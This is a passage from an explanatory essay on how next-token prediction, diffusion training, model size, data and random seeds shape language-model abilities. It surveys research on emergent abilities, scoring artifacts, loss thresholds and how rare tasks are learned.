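*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that, across existing models, better compression tends to go with better performance. But this correlation is over many abilities at once, and none of this proves that better compression means better performance on any particular task.

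### What a rare skill is worth

The value of a skill for prediction is how often it matters times how much it helps when it does:

saving per token = frequency × ln(probability with the skill / probability without it)

Suppose a skill matters at one token in 10,000, where it raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9. This lowers the loss at that token by ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. Averaged over all tokens, the reduction is about 0.00022 nats per token, too little to see on a loss curve.

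Training can pick up a skill even if few tokens need it, because backpropagation works from the error on each token and not just from the average. When the model lacks the skill, its error on the tokens that need it is 2.3 nats, which is large. A trillion tokens of text contain 100 million such tokens.

A rough calculation shows how such a signal can stand out. It assumes that one token in 10,000 needs the skill, that every token pushes the parameters equally hard, and that the tokens needing the skill all push in one direction while the rest push in random directions. The consistent pushes add up in proportion to their number, but the random ones mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number. After 100 million tokens, both totals are about 10,000 pushes. After a trillion, the consistent total is 100 million and the random total is about a million, so the signal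 is 100 times as strong as the noise. Real training is messier because the useful direction changes as the model does, but the calculation suggests that training can pick up even a tiny average gain.

A model can also fail to learn the rare skill because it learns more common regularities instead. A regularity that lowers the loss by only 0.01 nats on half of all tokens lowers the average loss by 0.005 nats per token, 23 times as much as the rare skill does. A model with too few parameters to learn both will tend to learn the common regularity, which is one reason larger models might acquire rarer skills.

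A shortcut can also remove most of the reward for learning a skill. If a simple rule already raises the right token's probability from 0.1 to 0.6, a full skill that raises it to 0.9 reduces the error by only another ln 1.5, or 0.4 nats, less than a fifth of the reduction without the rule. And if a skill has several parts that help only in combination, learning one part alone doesn't reduce the error, so training doesn't favor it.

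### Equal loss, unequal ability

Because the loss is an average, two models can have the same loss but different skills. One might be better at chemistry and the other at football, by amounts that cancel out in the average. So a model could gain one skill and lose another without its loss changing, which contradicts Nolfi's "always".

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports a less obvious gap. The researchers generated sentences from a random grammar so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained models to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to test whether it could recover grammatical categories that the sentences never state.

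One model with 235 million parameters was trained normally, and another was trained with an added objective meant to spoil the second step without raising the loss. The third entry was a hypothetical lookup table that represents each sentence only by the exactly correct probabilities.

| Model | Loss | Category task A (% correct) | Category task B (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
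| Training meant to spoil the representations | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The lookup table scored worst even though it had the lowest loss. Larger models also scored higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and in some runs the scores kept improving after the loss stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to random noise in training. Among solutions with equal loss, the noise pushes training toward those that small parameter changes hardly affect, and these solutions tend to represent the text more usefully. The researchers prove a version of this for strings of matching brackets. A model can work out a missing bracket by counting opening and closing brackets, or by combining a large number of random features. Both methods predict perfectly, but the counting method is less sensitive to small parameter changes, and only it carries over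 to strings in which the brackets do not match.

This may not apply much to chatbots. The models were trained to fill in blanks in simplified data and came close to the lowest possible loss, which models trained on real text have not reached. The classifier also measures what someone could build on a model with further training, not what the model writes. Two next-token models that gave identical probabilities in every context would write the same text and pass the same tests. For ordinary models of different sizes, loss is a fairly good guide to ability, and Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a threshold.

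### When training does not find the skill

Next-token prediction does not, in principle, rule out planning ahead. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a perfect next-token predictor would also produce perfect plans. But *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task that is easy to solve but that next-token training fails to teach.

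The task is like reading a simple map. Several roads lead out from a central town, each through a series of numbered towns. The prompt lists the road segments in random order, then gives the starting town and a destination at the end of one of the roads. The model has to list the towns along the way. The easy method is to trace the road back from the destination and then reverse the list.

During training, though, the model always sees the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. Once it has the first town on the road, it can find each later town by looking for the segment that starts at the previous one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The model only needs to plan when choosing the first town. To choose correctly, it has to chain all the backward steps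 internally, and if it gets one step wrong, it does no better than guessing.

The researchers trained models on 200,000 maps until they got every one right, then tested them on new maps of the same shape. On the new maps, the models chose the road at random, so they were right about half the time with two roads and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a wrong first town, the models nearly always followed that road to its end. GPT-2, already pretrained on text, and Mamba, which is not a transformer, failed in the same way. But even models trained from scratch could learn the route when they had to write it backward from the destination.

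The error reflects the missing skill here. With two roads, a model that guesses the first town has an error of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at that token, and a model that plans has none. Nolfi is right about the measure in this case, but a reliable measure is not enough for training to produce the skill.

This problem differs from the more familiar one, that small errors accumulate as a model writes. With a 1% chance of error at each token, an answer of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. A program that checks the answer and backtracks could repair these errors, but it would not give the model a plan it never learned.

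Hiding the earlier part of the answer during training removes the shortcut. This worked on some of the easier maps, but on most maps the models could not learn even the training examples. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept ordinary next-token training but added a later part of the route to the training data, before the answer, as a subgoal. The models could then find longer routes.

Ordinary text often has headlines, abstracts and outlines that indicate what comes later, so the map task may exaggerate the problem for models trained on the web. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but have not tested, that the problem affects story writing, where an author may need to work out the backstory before writing the opening conflict.

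### Errors that follow likely text

The training objective can affect how a model uses a skill it has already acquired. In one example, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence written in a simple cipher that shifts every letter 12 places along the alphabet. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

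McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression is another name for next-token prediction) that models would do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. GPT-4 decoded a cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. The probability of the input mattered less than the probability of the output.

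GPT-4 also did better when the task was more common. It could multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got an example wrong when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It was also much better at shifting letters by 13 places than by 12, and the 13-place shift is over 100 times as common online.

We would expect a good predictor to make these errors. Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favors an odd word over an ordinary one by 10 to 1, but the ordinary word is 100 times as common in that position. The ordinary word is then 10 times as probable overall. Weighing the evidence this way lowers the loss on web text, where odd words are rare and often mistakes. But when the odd word is the correct decoding of a cipher, the same weighing leads the model to choose the ordinary word, which is fluent but wrong.

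Later training reduces the problem, but it did not remove it in the first reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 and found that its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Both figures are much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task. A difference reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words into reverse alphabetical order when they all began with the same letter.

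A model's written reasoning can show the same tendency. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, decoded a cipher correctly but kept doubting its answer because the decoded text did not make sense in English, according to *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025). Current models are much stronger and may rarely fail at ciphers this simple. The older results still show that training on text prediction rewards a skill mainly on the kinds of text people write, and much less on the unusual cases that would show whether the skill is general.

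### Does the order of prediction matter?

Next-token prediction divides the hard task of producing a text into many easier steps. The DeepMind researcher Sander Dieleman (2026) points out in *Continuous diffusion language models* that this is a natural way to divide the task, but not the only one. If models that predict text in other ways also develop abilities far from their training objective, then predicting from left to right cannot be essential to developing them.

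The main alternative is the diffusion language model. In its most common form, training hides a random share of the tokens in a text, anywhere from almost none to all of them, and the model predicts the hidden ones from whatever remains on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with a row of blanks, fills in those where its predictions have the highest probability, and repeats until none are left. The training loss is an upper limit on the number of nats the model needs to encode the text, so the compression argument applies to diffusion models too.

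*Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. It could learn in context and, after fine-tuning, follow instructions. Its overall scores were close to those of Meta's LLaMA3 8B, a next-token model. It also did better than GPT-4 at completing poems in reverse order, according to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025). Left-to-right models often have trouble with such reversals.

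Its successor, iLLaDA, was trained on 12 trillion tokens. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares the base models with Qwen2.5 7B, a next-token model trained on 18 trillion.

| Test (score) | LLaDA 8B | iLLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 | 74.8 | 71.9 |
| Varied hard reasoning (BBH) | 49.7 | 71.3 | 63.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.3 | 81.9 | 78.9 |
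| Programming (HumanEval) | 35.4 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| Average of eight tests | 51.1 | 63.9 | 63.3 |

After post-training, iLLaDA fell behind Qwen2.5, averaging 67.1 against 77.1. Nie and colleagues think this is largely because Qwen2.5 also had reinforcement learning. The comparison is not controlled, since the models differ in data as well as method, and Qwen2.5 is no longer a leading model. But it is strong evidence that a model can acquire reasoning and mathematical skills without being trained to predict the next token in order.

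Left-to-right prediction seems to need less computation than diffusion. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters. A diffusion model that works on the whole text at once needed 12.8 times as much computation as a next-token model to predict text equally well. An earlier estimate was 16 times, partly because it was based on how well diffusion models fill in tokens in random orders, which they do not use when writing.

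The gap shrinks when the model writes blocks of tokens in order and uses diffusion only within each block. In the most efficient design, the gap was a factor of 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 for blocks of 4. A block of one token would be next-token prediction. Diffusion may have the advantage when text is scarce, since Nie and colleagues cite studies in which diffusion models learned more from repeated passes over the same data.

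Many developers of diffusion models start from a finished next-token model because training from scratch is expensive. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this for *LLaDA2.0*, which has 100 billion parameters. Mardani (2026), in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, did it for models with 3 and 8 billion parameters that are competitive in mathematics and programming. Such models are poor evidence that diffusion produces these abilities by itself, because they probably inherited many of them. They do suggest that the two kinds of prediction draw on much the same knowledge. Google converted its Gemma 4 model with less than a tenth of the tokens used to train the original, and the converted model could still write from left to right almost as well as before (Thakoor, 2026, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*).

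## Do these abilities appear only in large models?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing at whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that left-to-right prediction or the network's design caused this. Google's PaLM used the same prediction method and design, but still beat guessing once it had 540 billion parameters. This result seems to support Nolfi's third enabling factor, very large data and models.

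Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On their graphs, accuracy stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rises well above it. On a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding two three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost none right, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA improved in the same way at 68 billion. On MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

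Even in these examples, the size at which an ability appears varies between models. LaMDA needed five times as many parameters as GPT-3 to do the same arithmetic. Chinchilla and an earlier model, Gopher, both beat guessing on MMLU, though Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. In one family of models, fine-tuning on written instructions hurt performance in those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion, but another team soon made it work in smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues accept that better data could make an ability appear in smaller models.

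### How scoring can create a jump

An ability can improve steadily and still seem to appear all at once, depending on how researchers score it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) make this objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose an answer is L tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, then

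share of exact answers = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

When a model's accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the share of ten-token answers it gets exactly right rises more than fivefold. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per token gets about one in 1,000 of these answers right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

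Schaeffer and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted only exact answers, performance jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model got more exact answers than expected by chance.

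In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. Most of the tasks may have used those scores anyway, so the re-scored outputs are better evidence. The researchers also produced a jump on purpose. Networks that reproduce small images improved steadily as they grew, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

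Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scores could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell as models grew, even while accuracy stayed near chance. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* also reports that small models improve consistently on tasks where the usual tests show almost no gain.

Averaging scores across easy and hard questions can also hide progress. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) grouped questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions first fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. At first the two trends canceled out, so the overall score stayed flat before it climbed.

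### What the scoring objection leaves open

The objection is only about how suddenly an ability appears. Nobody disputes that larger models can do more, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, and Schaeffer himself says in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* that bigger models perform better. His paper also leaves open the possibility that some emergent abilities are real. The science committee of the US House of Representatives therefore went too far when it wrote, as CSET recounts, that statistical analysis had "debunked" the idea of emergent abilities.

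For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. Wei answered the objection by saying that only the right answer counts in arithmetic. CSET similarly argues that a model that can almost do a task is often not much more useful than one that can't do it at all. It adds that researchers devised the smooth scores only after they knew where the jumps were. The paper does not settle whether anyone could have used such scores to predict the jumps.

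Some abilities also require a model of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers, with the number depending on the task's difficulty. A shallower network lacks the ability however the task is scored. But this minimum applies to depth, and a model can have many layers and still be small by current standards.

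### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that pretraining loss, which depends on both size and data, is a better guide to what a model can do than its number of parameters. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks throughout training. They also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, whatever their size.

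On eight of the tasks, including trivia, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. Scores then rose gradually as loss fell further.

To check whether the scoring caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures. The threshold still appeared in the probability that the models gave to the right option. But the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, improved earlier. This score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better.

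But a better Brier score does not always mean more ability. On a question with four options, a model with no ability on the task scores 0.75 if it gives each option 25%. If it gives 70% to an option picked at random and 10% to each of the others, it averages 1.02. It can therefore improve from 1.02 to 0.75 just by spreading its probability evenly. In this experiment, the models did no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold.

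The MMLU threshold might partly reflect the point at which models learn to answer multiple-choice questions at all. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reading test RACE has a similar format and showed no threshold, while GSM8K showed one and isn't multiple-choice. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tasks are simply harder.

If the loss is what matters, more data can make up for a smaller model. The scaling law, with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, gives these combinations for a loss of 2.2:

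| Parameters | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 32 billion | 39 billion |
| 6 billion | 106 billion |
| 1.5 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Under 0.8 billion | No amount is enough |

These numbers only illustrate the trade-off. Loss depends on the text and the tokenizer, so a loss of 2.2 does not mean the same thing in every experiment. Du and colleagues' own 6-billion-parameter models still scored close to chance on the four hard tasks after training on as many as 500 billion tokens.

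For the same reason, nobody can apply the threshold of 2.2 to another company's model. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces, for example, raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. Du and colleagues used one mix of text, one tokenizer and one architecture. They also read losses and scores off the published graphs for Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. Most of these points also fell on a single curve, except those from the largest model early in its training. But the researchers did not test networks of a very different design, and models trained on different text could have equal losses but quite different skills.

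### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Graphs of emergent abilities usually show one model at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained 200 small transformers at each size, varying only the random seed. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers fairly well and those that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

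A single run at each size can therefore be misleading. Suppose the chance of success is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. Someone who trains one of each has a 32% chance of seeing only the large one succeed, which would look as if the ability emerges only at the largest size.

The clusters remained even when Zhao and colleagues gave partial credit by measuring the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously as a model improves. The experiment also shows a difference between the smallest size at which an ability is possible and the size at which it becomes likely. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width, but models had to be larger before most runs succeeded. In a counting task, models with one layer never managed longer sequences,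 however wide they were. Over part of the range of widths, wider models did worse at counting on average because fewer runs succeeded.

A grammar task gave similar results. Models had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both the correct rule of English and a simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. The rules give different results for a sentence like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the simpler rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Models with three layers followed neither rule consistently. The 80 models with six layers were more systematic, but while most learned the correct rule, some learned the simpler one.

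To test existing language models, the researchers took two versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last part of each network to random values. They then trained them further on a mix of news and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, runs of the smaller model scored either near 0% or at least 25%, while the larger model consistently scored around 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the low and high runs differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer with one of the options, which requires much less than academic knowledge. When MMLU questions made up more than 20% of the mix, the smaller model also scored around 25% or more in every run.

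Nobody has trained a model the size of GPT-3 hundreds of times, so it is hard to say how much luck contributed to the original jumps. But the experiments show that one model's failure to learn something is weak evidence that other models of its size can't.

### Small models that match older large ones

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* lists PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, as the smallest model to pass 60% on MMLU in 2022. Two years later, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini passed that mark with 3.8 billion parameters, a 142-fold reduction. In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao, Cai and colleagues measured the wider trend using 29 open base models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. For each model, they estimated how large a reference model would have to be to do equally well, and divided that by the model's actual size. The best ratio doubled about every 3.3 months,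 so the size needed for a given score halved in that time.

At that rate, the required size falls about 150-fold in two years, close to the drop from PaLM to Phi-3-mini. But both estimates rely on well-known public tests. Spiesberger and colleagues found that reworded test questions in the training data can raise scores on such tests, so the size needed for the underlying skills may have fallen less than estimated.

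Small models also vary widely on newer tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several of these, including tests of programming, physics and factual knowledge, in its Intelligence Index. In November 2026, two models with 33 and 27 billion parameters both scored 20, while Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion, scored 6 (*Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A month later, a Chinese model that has 15 billion parameters but uses only 2.8 billion for each token scored 11, according to Artificial Analysis' article on MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B (2026).

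A small model can match a larger one by training on better text or through distillation, in which it learns from a larger model's output. If better text is enough, the ability doesn't require a large model. If distillation is necessary, a large model may have to acquire the ability first, even though a small one can then learn it.

LLaMA-13B is the clearest evidence that better data can make up for having fewer parameters. It beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters, which Du and colleagues attribute to more training text and better filtering. Most of that text was written before chatbots were common, so distillation probably contributed little to the result.

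Phi-3-mini is harder to interpret. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes its performance entirely to the training data, which combined heavily filtered web pages with synthetic text written by language models. Exercises and explanations from a larger model can pass on its skills, so better data and distillation overlap here. Xiao and colleagues found that models deliberately made by distillation, or by removing parameters from a finished model, usually had a worse ratio than the originals. Deliberate compression therefore probably doesn't explain the trend, though synthetic training text still might.

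Knowledge of rare facts has been much harder to fit into small models. In November 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a 30-billion-parameter model built on the base model of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) compares it with Nvidia's finished version of Nano and with the much larger Nemotron 3 Super. *Sakana's 30B Namazu Small Beats Nvidia's 120B Nemotron Super on 25 Benchmarks* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores.

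| Test | Namazu Small (30 billion) | Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 tests | 60.1 | 56.2 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 73.5 | 36.1 |
| Reading long documents | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Facts from memory (SimpleQA Verified) | 6.8 | 18.1 |

Nvidia's version of Nano averaged 50.2, so further training added about 10 points without making the model larger. The smaller model did much better than the larger one when it could look up information, but much worse when it had to rely on recall.

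*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found the same pattern across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. On about 1,300 factual questions, from well known to very obscure, accuracy closely followed the logarithm of model size. Newer models scored hardly higher than older ones of the same size. The improvement over time was a tenth of what the halving trend would predict, and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li had dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed, which probably exaggerates the link with size. Even so, the contrast with reasoning and programming scores is large.

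### Is size necessary?

A model needs more than size to develop these abilities. Muse Glimmer's score was less than a third of a slightly smaller model's, and training runs with the same design and data can succeed or fail depending on the random seed.

Each ability probably requires a minimum model size, but the size of the first model to show an ability is only an upper limit on that minimum. Later models have lowered many of these limits by a factor of ten or more. The limits for recalling rare facts have hardly dropped, presumably because a model has to store each fact separately.

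Above the minimum size, a larger model can partly make up for having less training data. It needs less text to reach the same loss, and it may also need fewer examples of a particular task. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a task made the ability appear in smaller models. Like the small Qwen model that needed a larger share of MMLU questions, those models were apparently large enough to learn the skill but got too few examples of it in pretraining.

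The evidence therefore supports Nolfi's third factor more strongly for data than for model size. Du and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, or 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Small models can now do much of what once required hundreds of billions of parameters, but they still need an enormous amount of text. Some also train on text that larger models generated.

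## What do larger models learn that smaller ones miss?

The scaling law implies that a small model can't fully catch up with a much larger one, however much text of the same kind it trains on. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the law predicts a loss of about 2.17 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on unlimited text, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) use this kind of gap to argue that a large model learns some part of the text that a small one never learns. They concede that the law may not hold for unlimited data, and the formula doesn't show which part the small model misses. Their experiments suggest that this part consists of rare and complex tasks.

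### Competition between common and rare tasks

Huang and colleagues trained small networks on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks. For each task, a network had to extract several features from its input, and each feature removed a certain amount of the task's error (its contribution). All the tasks shared one layer, whose width, or number of units, limited how many features the network could hold. The researchers proved that the network with the lowest average error keeps the features with the highest utility:

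utility = frequency of the task × contribution of the feature

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the training data and another makes up 5%. Each task has five features, with contributions of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. The features then rank as follows.

| Width needed | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 × 1 = 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 = 0.238 |
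| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 = 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 = 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 × 1 = 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 = 0.038 |
| 7 | Rare task, second | 0.05 × 1/4 = 0.013 |

Networks with one to four units learn nothing of the rare task, even though four units are enough to remove 97% of the error on the common task. A fifth unit learns the rare task's first feature, which removes 68% of that task's error. The average error over both tasks falls by only 0.05, from 0.11 to 0.06.

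Small networks fail to learn the rare task because of the other tasks in the data. Even a network with one unit could learn the rare task's first feature if it trained on that task alone, and two units would be enough if the task made up a quarter of the data. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model larger. When they trained some networks for ten times as long, the networks still did not learn the tasks they had missed.

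### Learning and forgetting

Huang and colleagues use gradient interference to explain how training reaches the outcome that the utility rule describes. A gradient is the direction in which a batch of training examples pushes the parameters. If two tasks push on the same parameters, learning one can undo what the network has learned about the other.

They illustrate this with a single unit that can serve either of two tasks. A batch from the rare task tilts the unit slightly toward that task, and each batch from the common task then pulls it back. If the tilt is small, then after G common batches

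remaining tilt = (1 − 2 × step size)^G × original tilt

With a step size of 0.01, 13% of the tilt is left after 100 common batches and almost none after 500. If the rare task appears only once every 500 batches, the unit starts from scratch each time.

A wider network has enough capacity to learn the common tasks with some left over. Once it has learned them, they produce little error, so their gradients change the weights only slightly. The maximum gradient size is proportional to the square root of the remaining error, so cutting that error a hundredfold cuts the maximum tenfold. The network can then retain what it has learned of a rare task until the next example of it.

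To separate the effect of forgetting from that of rarity, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied a batch with enough examples to keep the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each of these batches but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to keep improving across batches.

### A test with planted tasks

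Huang and colleagues then tested the idea on OLMo language models, which they trained from scratch with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens. They added examples of two tasks that no web page would contain to the ordinary training text. Each task used 100 random words with secret values from 0 to 99, and each example consisted of two of these words and an answer. In the comparison task, the answer was one of two further words, depending on whether the first value was smaller than the second. In the addition task, the answer was the word whose value was the sum of the two values, with the hundreds dropped. The models trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers tested them on the other half.

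The frequency of the planted comparison examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch of about 4 million tokens to one every ten batches. At 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes had nearly the same loss on the task when they had the same loss on ordinary text, though the larger models improved faster on both. At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another while their loss on ordinary text continued to fall. At this rate, each training pair would have come up about ten times over 50,000 batches.

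This qualifies Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss have nearly equal abilities, whatever their size. The finding may hold for tasks that are common enough in the training text but not for rare ones.

The larger models also did better on pairs that were not in their training data, so they had not merely memorized the pairs. In a model that had learned the comparison task, the researchers found a single direction that encoded the order of the 100 words. When they changed a word's position along this direction, the model's answer changed as expected 96% of the time. The direction was clearer in larger models and in those trained on the task more often.

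The spacing of examples mattered here too. A model that received 100 examples every 100 batches ended with a higher loss on the task than one that received a single example every batch.

The evidence for interference itself is weaker. The researchers looked at the neurons most involved in the comparison task and measured how closely the changes caused by ordinary text matched the changes that would teach the task. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The score averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with large swings from batch to batch, and almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model, so ordinary text disturbed these neurons much more in the small model. But the average was positive, which means ordinary text was not consistently pushing against the task, and Huang and colleagues attribute the overlap to random collisions. The spacing experiment seems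 to be better evidence of forgetting.

### Finding where to look

A model may also miss an ability because it never learns which part of the text to attend to. For every token, each attention head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on a weighted average of the information at those tokens. The full set of weights for a text is the head's attention pattern. In "Mary lost her keys", a head that links pronouns to their referents might give most of its weight at "her" to "Mary".

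In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when such patterns form. They used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. They compared five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each using a different random seed. In one copying task, the prompt gave a string of numbers and then repeated all but the last, which the model had to supply. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues had already shown that the seed can determine whether a model learns a task. In Pythia, the seed also affected when a model learned it, and larger models learned earlier on average.

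The change was abrupt. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, describes a 410-million-parameter run in which the probability of the right number stayed near zero for most of training and then jumped to about 0.6. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection about all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the jump, because probability is a continuous measure. But late checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so a change that looks instant may have happened gradually between them.

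The jump coincided with a change in attention. Two heads that had spread their weight almost evenly came to focus, one on the previous token and the other on the part of the string to copy. To test whether this caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues used a technique called patching:

1. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that could do the task and recorded one head's attention pattern.
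2. They ran the same prompt through the checkpoint before it, which could not do the task, and replaced that head's pattern with the recorded one. The rest of the older model stayed as it was.
3. They measured how much the probability of the right answer rose, and repeated this for every head.
4. They patched the most helpful heads together, up to 16 of them.

Patching recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. It did the same on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. In the last task, an attention head that had given much of its weight to "John" switched to "Mary", the right answer.

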